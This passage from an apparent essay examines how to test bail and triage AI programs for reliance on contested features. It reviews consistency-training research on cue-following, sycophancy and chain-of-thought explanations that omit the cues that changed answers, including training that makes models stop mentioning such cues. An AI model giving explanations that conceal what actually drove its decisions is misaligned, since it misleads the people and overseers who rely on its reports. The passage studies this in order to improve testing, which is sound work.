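If 66 recommendations move towards detention and 4 towards release, C is 0.89, and the program is clearly treating unemployment as a reason to detain. If the numbers are 40 and 30, C is only 0.14. Chance could also produce a low value, so the tester has to check how many recommendations change when the same cases are rerun unaltered. If only about ten change, five in each direction, chance can't account for 30 moves towards release.

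To check whether the program's explanations disclose the effect of employment, the tester counts how many mention it in the files where the swap changed the recommendation. Researchers already run a similar check with cues, which are hints in a question that point to an answer without giving evidence for it. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) read 1,040 responses in which a model had given the answer that a cue suggested. For most kinds of cue, no response mentioned the cue.

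A program that is consistent and accurately reports the factors it uses can still be badly prejudiced. The triage program that ranks disabled patients last could report this every time and score perfectly. Consistency also depends on which cases count as similar. Under Dancy's holism, unemployment can count against one defendant, because he has less to keep him in town, and in favour of another, who stole food after losing his job. Restricting the files to one offence helps, but a particularist could fairly reply that two shoplifting cases may differ in this way.

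Training can also undermine the check on explanations. A common method, introduced by Chua and colleagues, takes the model's answer to a question without a cue and trains the model to write the same answer when the cue is present. The original answer doesn't mention the cue, so the training discourages mentioning it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on two open models in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. On questions where the cue still changed the answer, the trained models mentioned the cue much less often than before training.

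Their alternative trains the model to give the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it. If the model chooses that answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without, the training rewards bringing the 40% down towards 5%, but places no direct restriction on what the model writes. This largely preserved mentions of the cue, although one of the two models mentioned the cue used in training less often. A tester should therefore ask how the developer trained the system before relying on its explanations.

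### Can agreed features stand in for the rest?

These four methods would matter less if a system that learned to ignore surnames also learned to ignore every other irrelevant feature. Some evidence about this comes from experiments on consistency training, which rewards a model for giving the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to ignore one cue, a user suggesting an answer. They then tested it on eight other cues and on new sets of questions. They also trained a control version on the model's own answers to questions without cues, to separate the effect of this training from that of further training in general. The table shows some of the results. Most percentages measure how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For the order of two answers, the percentage measures how often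 the model's choice changed when the answers were swapped.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

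The effect of the untrained cues fell by 37% on average, but about a third of that fall also appeared in the control. The training reduced the effect of the order of two answers no more than the control did, although order is among the least controversial features to test. Chua and colleagues suggest that order is harder to fix because the prompt contains no cue text for the model to ignore.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) later applied the same method to newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models. Gemini resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86.0% of the time before training and 89.2% afterwards, while the largest Gemma 3 model improved from 67.8% to 79.5%. The tests used new questions but the same kind of cue as the training, so they don't show that the improvement transfers to other cues.

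In the newest comparison, which tests other cues, training against one cue transferred to the others only to a limited extent. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small open models with four methods, always placing the user's suggestion before the question. All four methods reduced the influence of that cue, but they had less effect on five other kinds of cue, and the method of Chua and colleagues hardly changed one model's response to those. When the trained cue came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its influence.

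A tester would learn little about contested features even from strong transfer between cues. A cue is usually an extra sentence that the model can learn to skip. A defendant's employment status is one of the facts of the case, and a program may have learned from thousands of past decisions that unemployment predicts detention. Suppose the program decides to detain Mr Baker because he is unemployed, and makes the same decision when the tester renames him Mr Turner. The two answers match, so training on surnames doesn't correct the program's reliance on employment status.

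Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, argue more generally that consistency training may strengthen a bad habit if the habit is stable under the changes used in training. They applied seven methods to 108 models deliberately given faults. The training usually reduced cheating on tasks but increased agreement with users' mistakes. It had little systematic effect on models that had learned to judge restaurant reviews partly by an incidental word. This last fault most resembles a bail program's reliance on employment, though a single word in a review is much simpler.

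### When training suppresses relevant information

A cue can be correct, so training a model to ignore cues may also make it ignore useful information. Gupta and colleagues tested this with questions that the models answered wrongly without a cue. Before training, the models followed a suggestion on more than half of these questions, whether it named the correct answer or a different wrong one. After training, they followed both far less, and the correct suggestion lost about as much influence as the wrong one. This is partly because a model can satisfy the training objective perfectly by ignoring every cue. Adjusting the training answers for whether the cue was correct mostly weakened the training instead of making it selective.

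Training can also reduce the influence of genuine evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also became 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note. But on questions about obscure people and things, the same model improved in both respects. Training for both goals at once reduced the conflict but didn't remove it.

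*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports a similar pattern in leading models. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test that used only wrong suggestions from users, but part of its advantage comes from changing its answer less often no matter who makes the suggestion. Instructions to resist the user's opinion also made the models less responsive to trustworthy sources.

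Models may be able to resist pressure from users and still accept correct corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned to resist users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7% of correct corrections, while models trained with a method that rewards better reasoning accepted 64.8 to 79.6%. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that resisting pressure and correcting mistakes trade off when a model has to stop reasoning early, but not when it has room to finish.

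Almost all of these experiments use factual questions with known answers, so applying their results to bail or triage is an inference. Still, a triage program trained to ignore small talk and unrelated stories inserted into patients' files might also give too little weight to a nurse's late note that the patient is pregnant. Tests confined to features that all sources agree are irrelevant would not reveal this.

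If invariance training carried over to contested features, that would itself be a problem. Suppose that training a bail program to ignore surnames and the order of arguments also made it ignore employment. The program would then treat employment as irrelevant, although the sources disagree about whether it is and nobody decided the question. The developer should therefore measure the effect of employment before and after training and report both figures in the contested tier.

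### A reply from the defender of strict unanimity

A defender of testing only agreed features can object that each of these extensions brings back a choice that some source rejects. Publishing a figure for disability suggests that counting disability is suspect, which some utilitarians deny. In a conditional test, someone has to choose the British guidance over the Australian. Narrowing the task means deciding where one step ends and the next begins, but a utilitarian may see guilt and punishment as one question about consequences. A consistency check assumes that a feature should count the same way in similar cases, which a particularist denies.

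This is correct, and calling the extra results "information" doesn't make the choices neutral. Strict unanimity also depends on disputed choices, such as which theories to consult and how many survey respondents must agree. But the tester makes those choices once for the whole list. The extensions add new choices for each feature, which gives a tester who wants a particular result more opportunities to get it.

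The objection is weakest against narrowing the task, because the unanimity rule applies fully to the narrower question once the tester has fixed it. A source that dislikes the division can still agree about the answer. Conditional tests are easy to defend when someone with authority has already chosen the standard. If a hospital has adopted the British guidance, a developer who sells it a triage program can't fairly object to a test based on that guidance. Without such a decision, the developer can reply that the program was never meant to follow it.

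The objection is strongest against checking whether a program uses a feature consistently, because sources that disagree about the feature may, for the same reasons, disagree about which cases are alike. If a program treats unemployment differently in two shoplifting cases, the tester can ask its developer to explain the difference, but shouldn't record a failure unless all four sources agree that the cases are alike.
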